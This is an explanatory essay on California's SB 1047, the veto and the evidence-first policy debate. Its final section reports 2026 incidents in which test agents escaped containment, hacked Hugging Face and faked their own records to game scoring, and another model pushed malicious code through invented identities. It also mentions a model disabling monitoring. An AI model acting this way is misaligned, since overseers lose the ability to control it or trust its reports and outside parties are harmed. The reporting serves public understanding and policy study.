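OpenAI had given its board the power to put the public interest ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but investors, employees and others forced it to reverse the decision within days. In *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, cites this as a failure of corporate structure and attributes the firing to the board's belief that Altman was leading the company down a dangerous technological path. The board's public explanation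 was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, so the episode is weak evidence of a dispute over safety but better evidence that a board designed to overrule commercial interests could not do so.

In an August 2024 interview, Senator Scott Wiener said that the large AI companies had repeatedly committed to testing their models for safety and that SB 1047 only held them to that commitment (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). An opponent could reply that a law is unnecessary if companies already do what it requires. Wiener's case therefore depends on a law making companies more likely to keep testing when it becomes expensive. A company that drops a voluntary test may suffer some embarrassment. Under a statute, it also risks a lawsuit, and its competitors have to run the test too, so it loses less by taking the time.

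Lin went further and inferred from the companies' opposition that most of them rejected mandatory regulation altogether. He noted that their leaders had signed a statement comparing AI's risks to pandemics and nuclear war, yet most of the companies, apart from Anthropic, had opposed the bill without trying to amend it. The inference is too strong, since a legal duty brings litigation and paperwork that a promise does not, and OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead. But Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, said OpenAI supported three federal bills, which concerned funding for a safety institute, AI education and a research resource. As he described them, none would have placed a safety duty on developers.

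Wiener also disagreed with Andrew Ng's argument that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI instead of models. He told Frazier that a person who uses a model to do something terrible should be held to account, but that the law should also require developers to make the model less likely to shut down the power grid if they reasonably can. He added that some of the people who recommended regulating applications were also opposing the bills that would do so.

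### The comparison with social media

Senator Wiener's main historical example was social media. In 2023 he said that society had made a mistake by letting it spread before anyone evaluated the risks, and that repeating the mistake with AI would be far more harmful.

The history supports part of this. Wiener told Frazier that Congress had passed no data privacy law and very little on social media because the technology industry had prevented it. California was also slow. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of SB 1047 that state law had first comprehensively defined "social media platform" only a few years earlier, and by then people had been arguing about the platforms' harms for years. Anyone who proposes waiting for evidence has to explain why lawmakers would act on it, and the history of social media gives little reason to expect that they would. An industry with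 billions of users and a large lobbying budget is also harder to regulate than a young one.

But the harms of social media developed gradually, and parents, researchers and journalists could observe them. Lawmakers had many chances to act, and a law passed late could still protect the next group of users. The example shows that politics can delay legislation even when lawmakers have plenty of warning. It is not evidence that AI will cause a sudden catastrophe, or that a catastrophe would come without warning, and Wiener's case for legislating early on AI depends heavily on harm being fast and irreversible.

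An early social media law might also have missed the problem, since legislators in 2005 would have had trouble foreseeing feeds that algorithms rank to hold people's attention. A general duty to assess risks might have worked better than a list of prohibited features, because companies would have had to keep examining their own products. SB 1047, however, tied its duties to mass casualties, very large financial losses and comparably grave harms. A social media law limited to those harms would have covered almost nothing that people now complain about.

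### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and lawmakers amended it ten times, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The table compares the March version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, the June version with the Assembly committee's amendments, and the final text in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

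| Provision | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Same as June |
| Developers exempt? | Yes, if they could rule out dangerous capabilities | No | No |
| Ban at "unreasonable risk" | On starting training and on release | On release and on commercial or public use | On release and on any use beyond training, testing and legal compliance |
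| Outside audits | As appropriate | Auditor's certificate needed before release from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to a new state division | Within 72 hours, to the same division | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labor | 10% of development cost, excluding labor | 10% of computing cost, after harm or an imminent threat |

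No model known in June 2024 met the bill's threshold. The Assembly committee thought it possible but unlikely that the model behind ChatGPT could cause one of the harms listed in the bill. The committee wanted a state body to revise the figure of 10^26 operations starting in 2027, because it might prove to be wrong. That body could not have changed the $100 million test, so if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could have fallen outside the law until the Legislature acted.

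Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, was harder to handle. Under the June version, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations was responsible for the result. Below that level the original developer remained responsible, even though someone else might have added almost a third of the computation needed for a model to be covered. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. OpenAI said that a model's behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

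The final text added a $10 million cost test for fine-tuning, but the drafters seem to have included it in one place where it didn't belong. Read literally, the definition of a "covered model derivative" excluded any copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Developers would still have had to assess the risks of fine-tuning in their safety plans, but several other duties applied only to covered models and their derivatives.

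Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, safeguards and conditions for ordering a shutdown. Senior staff had to make sure the company followed it. The final text also required the developer to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and to show the attorney general the full version on request.

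A full shutdown required a developer to stop training a model and shut down every copy it controlled. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier version would make developers responsible for copies that other people controlled, and the Assembly committee rewrote the definition to exclude those copies. The change made the duty workable for open models, but the shutdown provision no longer covered copies of a dangerous model that outsiders had downloaded.

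Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. An earlier draft told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, but the Assembly committee replaced the word because, under its dictionary definition, a company might only have to try to hold back. The final text also restricted the developer's own use of a dangerous model for purposes other than training, evaluation and legal compliance. This matters for loss of control because a company can use a model on its own systems long before releasing it.

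The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how carefully it had investigated the risks, and how it compared with developers of similar models. The last factor is in tension with the argument about incentives, because if pressure for speed leads every company to neglect the same precautions, each will look normal compared with the others. The bill said, however, that none of these factors was conclusive.

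Lawmakers also rewrote the bill's marginal-risk test. In the March version, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee feared that this would excuse a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The final text instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. Harm from a model that only repeated a textbook would not have counted, but harm from one that helped an attacker fix a failed experiment might have.

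**Audits and incident reports.** From 2026 a developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The committee's June proposal would have started audits later, but it also required an auditor's certificate before a developer could release a model. Developers also had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of important controls, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

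Companies that rent out computing power also had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, if they operated a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed.

The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, and for later violations it could reach 30%. For a model that had just passed the $100 million threshold, the maximum for a first violation was $10 million. That is 2% of $500 million, the smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm. The attorney general could also sue for damages, including punitive damages.

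### What the August amendments removed

By August, Wiener had negotiated with several companies, including Anthropic. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, Calvin presented the resulting amendments as a way to protect the state's AI industry while keeping the most advanced models safe. The amendments removed criminal liability for perjury and the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' reports. Maginative reported that the division's work on thresholds and guidance moved to the existing Government Operations Agency. The amendments kept a supervising board and expanded it from five members to nine.

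The standard of conduct also changed. The June text required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, while the final text required the developer to take "reasonable care". That standard was familiar, because California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, but the bill applied it to preparations a company makes before anyone is hurt.

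The change to the fines did more damage to the bill's purpose. After the August amendments, the attorney general could have collected the large fines only if a violation had caused death, injury or property loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests would not have paid them if no such harm or threat resulted. The final text still let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction without meeting that condition, so the state could have forced a developer to comply before harm occurred. But the state would have had to discover the violation first, which made the audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections more important.

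### Supporters, opponents and votes

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that large technology companies had for decades "put profits over the public interest". The June list of supporters also included the state council of the Service Employees International Union, AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research, and some small AI companies and investors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered support if lawmakers amended the bill.

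The bill's best-known academic supporters were Bengio, Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not create a licensing system. A week later, in a reply to Fei-Fei Li's criticism, Bengio (2024) described the bill as a measured first step. The four were not committed to this design. In a later letter, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues supported SB 813, the bill on independent verification organizations, as the best-designed model yet.

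Most of the registered opponents were trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce and including some with no obvious connection to AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. No large AI developer appeared on either list in June under its own name, though Google, Meta and OpenAI later objected in letters. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted that government had a role in regulating AI but called these requirements "premature". Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments had improved it but still saw substantial problems in its basic design.

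Anthropic, by contrast, moved toward supporting the bill. In July it had offered its support if Wiener amended the bill, and Wiener told Frazier in early August that Anthropic's proposals included dropping the Frontier Model Division. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the one it had suggested. It now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and still found some provisions worrying or unclear. Although the endorsement was cautious and Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill, it counts against the claim that no frontier developer could work under such a law. Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, also praised the bill.

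The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Some sources give different figures for the last two votes. Ghaffary (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 9 that evening, perhaps from a count made while members were still voting, since a bill needs 41 votes to pass. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gave 49 to 15, which differs from the official count by one member's vote. His office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the final Senate vote as 29 to 9, one vote short of the official result.

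Opposition grew even as lawmakers softened the bill, perhaps partly because few people outside Sacramento had paid attention at first. No committee member voted against it until July, and the number of senators opposed rose from one in May to nine in August. Representative Zoe Lofgren admitted in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that she had not expected the bill to move quickly. The final Senate vote exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

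## The view that legislation should wait for evidence

Some people think frontier models may well be dangerous but doubt that anyone knows enough yet to write good rules for them. A rule written too early may burden the wrong companies or require a safeguard that does not work, and lawmakers may then assume they have dealt with the danger. People who hold this view disagree about what the state should do in the meantime. Some would leave developers alone until the science improves, while others would make developers disclose what they know to speed it up. Governor Gavin Newsom relied on the evidence-first position when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

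### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that California should regulate AI companies and said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. He first objected that SB 1047 covered only models that were very large and very expensive to train. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

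He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, including whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting, helped make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would have faced stringent standards even if it performed only basic functions.

Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. But both complaints can be true, since a poor measure of danger will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. The bigger problem is that Newsom's alternative suits harms that depend heavily on where a company uses the model, such as discrimination in hiring or a wrong diagnosis. It is less suited to the risk that someone will get help with a pathogen from a general-purpose chatbot, because the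 setting may be an ordinary home computer.

Newsom gave no evidence that small models were about to become so dangerous, so by his own standard that part of the message was speculative. It was also a reason to cover more models, which the veto did not do. But his concern gained some support within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a fairly small developer could build a very capable model, and that reaching a given level of performance took less computation than before.

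Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and enforceable penalties. He disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and with those who thought California had no role in national security risks. But he would not accept a law that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

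Whether these statements are consistent depends on what counts as empirical evidence. If it means harm that has already happened, Newsom contradicted himself, because the state would have to wait for a smaller disaster before it could prevent a larger one. If it includes measurements of what models can do and how quickly they are improving, the state can collect the evidence first and still act before the harm. The word "trajectory" suggests he meant the latter, though "demonstrable risks" and "actual threats" suggest a stricter standard. The two statements can therefore be reconciled, but Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough or when he expected to have it, so his message would allow the state to wait indefinitely.

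Newsom's call for safety protocols is harder to reconcile with his veto of a bill that required them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mainly have required developers who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow such a protocol. The bill also had some empirical basis. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) notes that Anthropic had said its work with experts on biological and cyber threats showed a trend toward serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. This was the company's judgment about where its own technology was heading.

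When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also sought more evidence, announcing that he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold as SB 1047, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had noted. He was evidently willing to accept a threshold based on size if it came with lighter duties.

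### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act on limited evidence may write ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed to the danger. The previous edition warned that if AI capabilities suddenly jumped, waiting could make a risk impossible to reduce.

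Waiting for evidence is difficult partly because gathering it takes time, and developers may have released a more capable model before researchers finish studying the current one. Developers also hold much of the evidence.

Waiting is useful only if better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm and could change what lawmakers do. A good laboratory study of whether AI helps people make pathogens might take a year and lead to a much better rule. If only an attack would persuade lawmakers, they gain nothing by waiting for one.

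*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a middle course called adaptive governance, in which officials act on the best evidence they have, say openly what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise the rules as they learn more. This is sensible, but it requires someone who can revise the rules quickly, and a statute that only the Legislature can amend can change only as fast as the Legislature acts.

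### What the Working Group counted as evidence

The group that Newsom convened became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions about it. Reviewers included Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, a skeptic of catastrophic risk.

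The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 17 June 2025) took no position on any particular bill, but it did take one on what counts as evidence. Medical policy often relies on randomized trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for lawmakers to insist on a single method. The Working Group therefore also accepted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. The group wrote that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

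The nuclear example shows that good evidence can exist before any harm, but it makes prediction look easier than it is for AI. Physicists can predict an explosion because they have a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of what the next model will be able to do.

Following Bengio's international review, the Working Group divided risks by the strength of the evidence for them. The evidence of harm was clear for scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It was growing but inconclusive for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they could cause harm on a societal scale within months. SB 1047 had dealt mainly with the risks for which the evidence was inconclusive.

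The evidence in that category had grown since the veto. In February 2025, OpenAI rated its risk level as medium for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field. When researchers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, the model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases.

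This kind of evidence can come before a catastrophe. It is much better evidence of capability than of harm, since a model that answers difficult virology questions may still be unable to guide someone through the laboratory work. The companies had also set their own thresholds and run many of the tests. The Working Group thought the tests of deceptive behavior probably did not show an immediate risk, but it warned that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so the results may understate the danger.

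Newsom had asked for a trajectory analysis, but the group mostly surveyed other people's findings. It did not forecast when models would become dangerous or say what result should lead to stricter rules. However, it concluded that the opportunity to set up good rules might not last, and that the consequences of inaction would be extremely severe if the most worried experts were right.

### Tobacco, energy and the early internet

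The Working Group studied how governments had acted, or failed to act, on incomplete evidence in the past. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. The companies paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty and backed research organizations that would call for more studies. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild, one-sentence warning on each pack, and weaker federal regulation displaced stronger efforts by the states. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies had known. Under a 1998 settlement, the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

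The energy case is more useful for judging risks nobody has yet observed, because much of the evidence came from simulations. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The Working Group argued that independent assessments could have given governments better evidence sooner.

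It also cited the Stern Review, a study for the British government that put the cost of reducing emissions at about 1% of global economic output a year. Failing to act could cost 5%, or as much as 20% with wider damage included. If spending 1% would fully prevent a 5% loss, it is worthwhile when the loss is at least 20% likely (1 ÷ 5). For a 20% loss, the threshold is 5%. Governments can therefore have good reason to act on a projection they think is probably wrong. The Working Group had no comparable figures for frontier AI, so it could not make the same calculation.

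Timing mattered most in the internet case. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, although researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but that did not fix the weaknesses his program had exposed. By the time the internet became commercial, too many systems depended on the original design for anyone to replace it easily.

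All three cases support early action, partly because the Working Group chose them knowing that the dangers had proved real. It did not examine a technology whose feared harms never occurred, or one that an early rule had crippled. Its shorter examples of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts were all successes. The tobacco case also differs from AI because researchers had data on the deaths of many smokers by the time of the first warning label, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

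Some commenters objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco and oil companies, voluntarily publish safety frameworks and test results. The Working Group replied in effect that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and that it remained to be seen whether they would keep their promises. The history gives good support to the narrower claim that a company profiting from a product should not be the only source of evidence about its dangers, even if the product turns out to be safe.

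### Why transparency and outside checks came first

The Working Group put transparency near the top of its recommendations because developers know the most about their models but disclose little of what they know. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. Developers averaged 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduced risks and 15% on the effects of their models after release. Lawmakers cannot easily tell whether a stricter rule is needed unless they know what developers already do about a risk. Disclosure also costs companies fairly little, since they already produce much of the information for their own use.

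A developer can disclose only what it has found, and it has reasons to present the findings favorably. The Working Group therefore wanted independent researchers to test models too, an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers' terms of service often hindered this testing, because they let a company ban or sue researchers who exposed flaws. The group recommended legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy.

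For harms that appear after release, the group recommended an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised starting with a narrow list of incidents, because broad criteria in other fields had made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also warned that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it.

The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It thought lawmakers should not rely on training computation alone, since test results and effects on the public are closer to what lawmakers care about. Because those measures become available only later, the group thought computation might work best as a simple first filter to decide which models deserve more scrutiny.

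Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations, as he announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The version before the Assembly that month would have required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for doing so, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the bill did not forbid the release, so lawmakers would have needed another law to stop a model that the evidence showed was too dangerous.

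### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Li and Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should be based on risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that without such evidence, major legislation might do more harm than good.

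The statement did support some early measures. It predicted much more powerful and risky models in the near future and called for a system to detect early warning signs as soon as possible. It also supported transparency requirements and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Its most original proposal was a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a particular dangerous capability, to specific policy responses. People who disagree about whether or when a capability will arrive might still agree on what to do if it does. But the statement did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be, so readers could not tell from it whether SB 1047 met that standard.

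Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that requiring strong evidence before legislating can prevent lawmakers from ever getting it. They agreed that evidence is indispensable but argued that the existing evidence is biased. In 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from the episode. Unprecedented failures are also hard to predict from past successes. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

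Companies can also influence policy by supplying most of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they provide. Asking for more evidence does not solve this problem if the same companies produce it.

Casper and colleagues compared calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They printed a passage from a 2024 letter about SB 1047 by Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress beside statements opposing action on smoking in 1965 and climate change in 1990, and invited readers to guess which was which. The similar wording proves little, because people who honestly find the evidence weak use much the same words as people who are stalling. A better test is whether they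 support measures that would produce more evidence, and the 2024 letter does fairly well on it.

They also charged that five of the statement's 17 signatories, including Li, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Readers of a political statement should know about such interests. Still, the Working Group that Li later co-led recommended new duties for AI companies, so it is hard to argue that her business interests led her to oppose regulation in general.

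In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding them to release a dangerous model. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and keep records. Casper and colleagues accepted that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because such rules produce evidence. They listed 15 process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

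A compute threshold is also easier to justify if it triggers only registration, because a badly chosen number then leads to some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban set at the wrong number can keep a harmless model off the market. Mandatory records also stop companies from protecting themselves by leaving dangers undocumented, which lawyers often advise because an opponent could later use the documents in court.

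SB 1047's requirements for published protocols, audits and incident reports were mostly process regulation, while its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. By Casper and colleagues' reasoning, a lack of evidence might have justified removing the ban but not rejecting the rest. Newsom could not remove the ban alone because he had to sign or veto the whole bill.

The line between the two kinds is less clear in practice. A required outside assessment is a process rule, but if it takes three months, it delays a product just as a temporary ban would. Casper and colleagues also wanted courts to compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, which could expose companies to expensive lawsuits. They answered that leading developers had already promised to do much of what the rules would require. That answer is fair for the leading developers but less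 reassuring for a smaller company that has made no such promise.

The two sides have since moved closer together. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a later paper in *Science* by Bommasani, Li and 18 other scholars sets out ways for policymakers to gather more evidence now. The two sides now disagree mostly about when the evidence would justify substantive rules.

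Kohler and Klaus suggested that this disagreement would be more productive if opponents of regulation said how severe, likely and imminent they think the harms are, and supporters said how far they would restrict AI development. Lawmakers could then agree on conditions in advance, as the 2024 blueprint proposed. For instance, they might decide that if independent testers found that a model greatly improved trained biologists' chances of making a dangerous pathogen, no developer could release a comparable model without approved safeguards. Neither the 2024 statement nor the Working Group's report contained a condition that specific.

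## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about the risk

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The attack made it harder for skeptics to argue that no AI system had done anything like what the legislators behind the California bills feared. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, a British government institute reported that a model from Anthropic had tried to slip malicious code into public software. Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders.

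Neither incident caused reported deaths or injuries, and in both the testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards. Whether the incidents show the need for a new law depends largely on what limited the damage and whether it would do so again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. On 8 July agents reached the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face, a New York company, hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

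Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

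Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, but it found no sign of wider damage there. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. Hugging Face cut off the attackers, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and then published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer. On 19 July an alarm went off about other activity on OpenAI's network, and a day later its investigators found Hugging Face credentials that matched the stolen ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face learned only that week who was responsible.

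OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent with a spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet. By 26 May agents had reached it, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They closed the gaps they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

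The May events make it harder to blame the attack entirely on a hacking test, because the agents in those training runs were trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein database file. OpenAI had unintentionally given at least one of them a task that was impossible without internet access, and the agent kept looking for a way to finish it.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. But over 90% of the 533 agents already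 active on the shared message board when the attack began quickly joined in, even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment.

The two accounts differ on what the models were trying to do. In its first statement, OpenAI said they were trying to steal test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test and were not trying to harm Hugging Face. They failed to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

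METR also found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, all of them apparently small trials. The agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people, but investigators depend on the same records. METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read them and acknowledged that it might have missed more sophisticated falsification.

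The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what a legislator worried about catastrophe would most want to know.

### The UK institute's test

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models were given a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations.

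Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing several identities and using them to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment.

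AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert, though the behavior had begun three days earlier. They found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute stressed that no agent had escaped its test environment, because the testers had provided the internet connection. But it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

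Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3%. These percentages are poor guides to how either model behaves elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs, the agent went beyond the test even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

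AISI's first report left open the possibility that the model attacked because it took the whole exercise for fiction. In a follow-up study on 23 October, AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance of the stakes is therefore not enough to explain the attacks.

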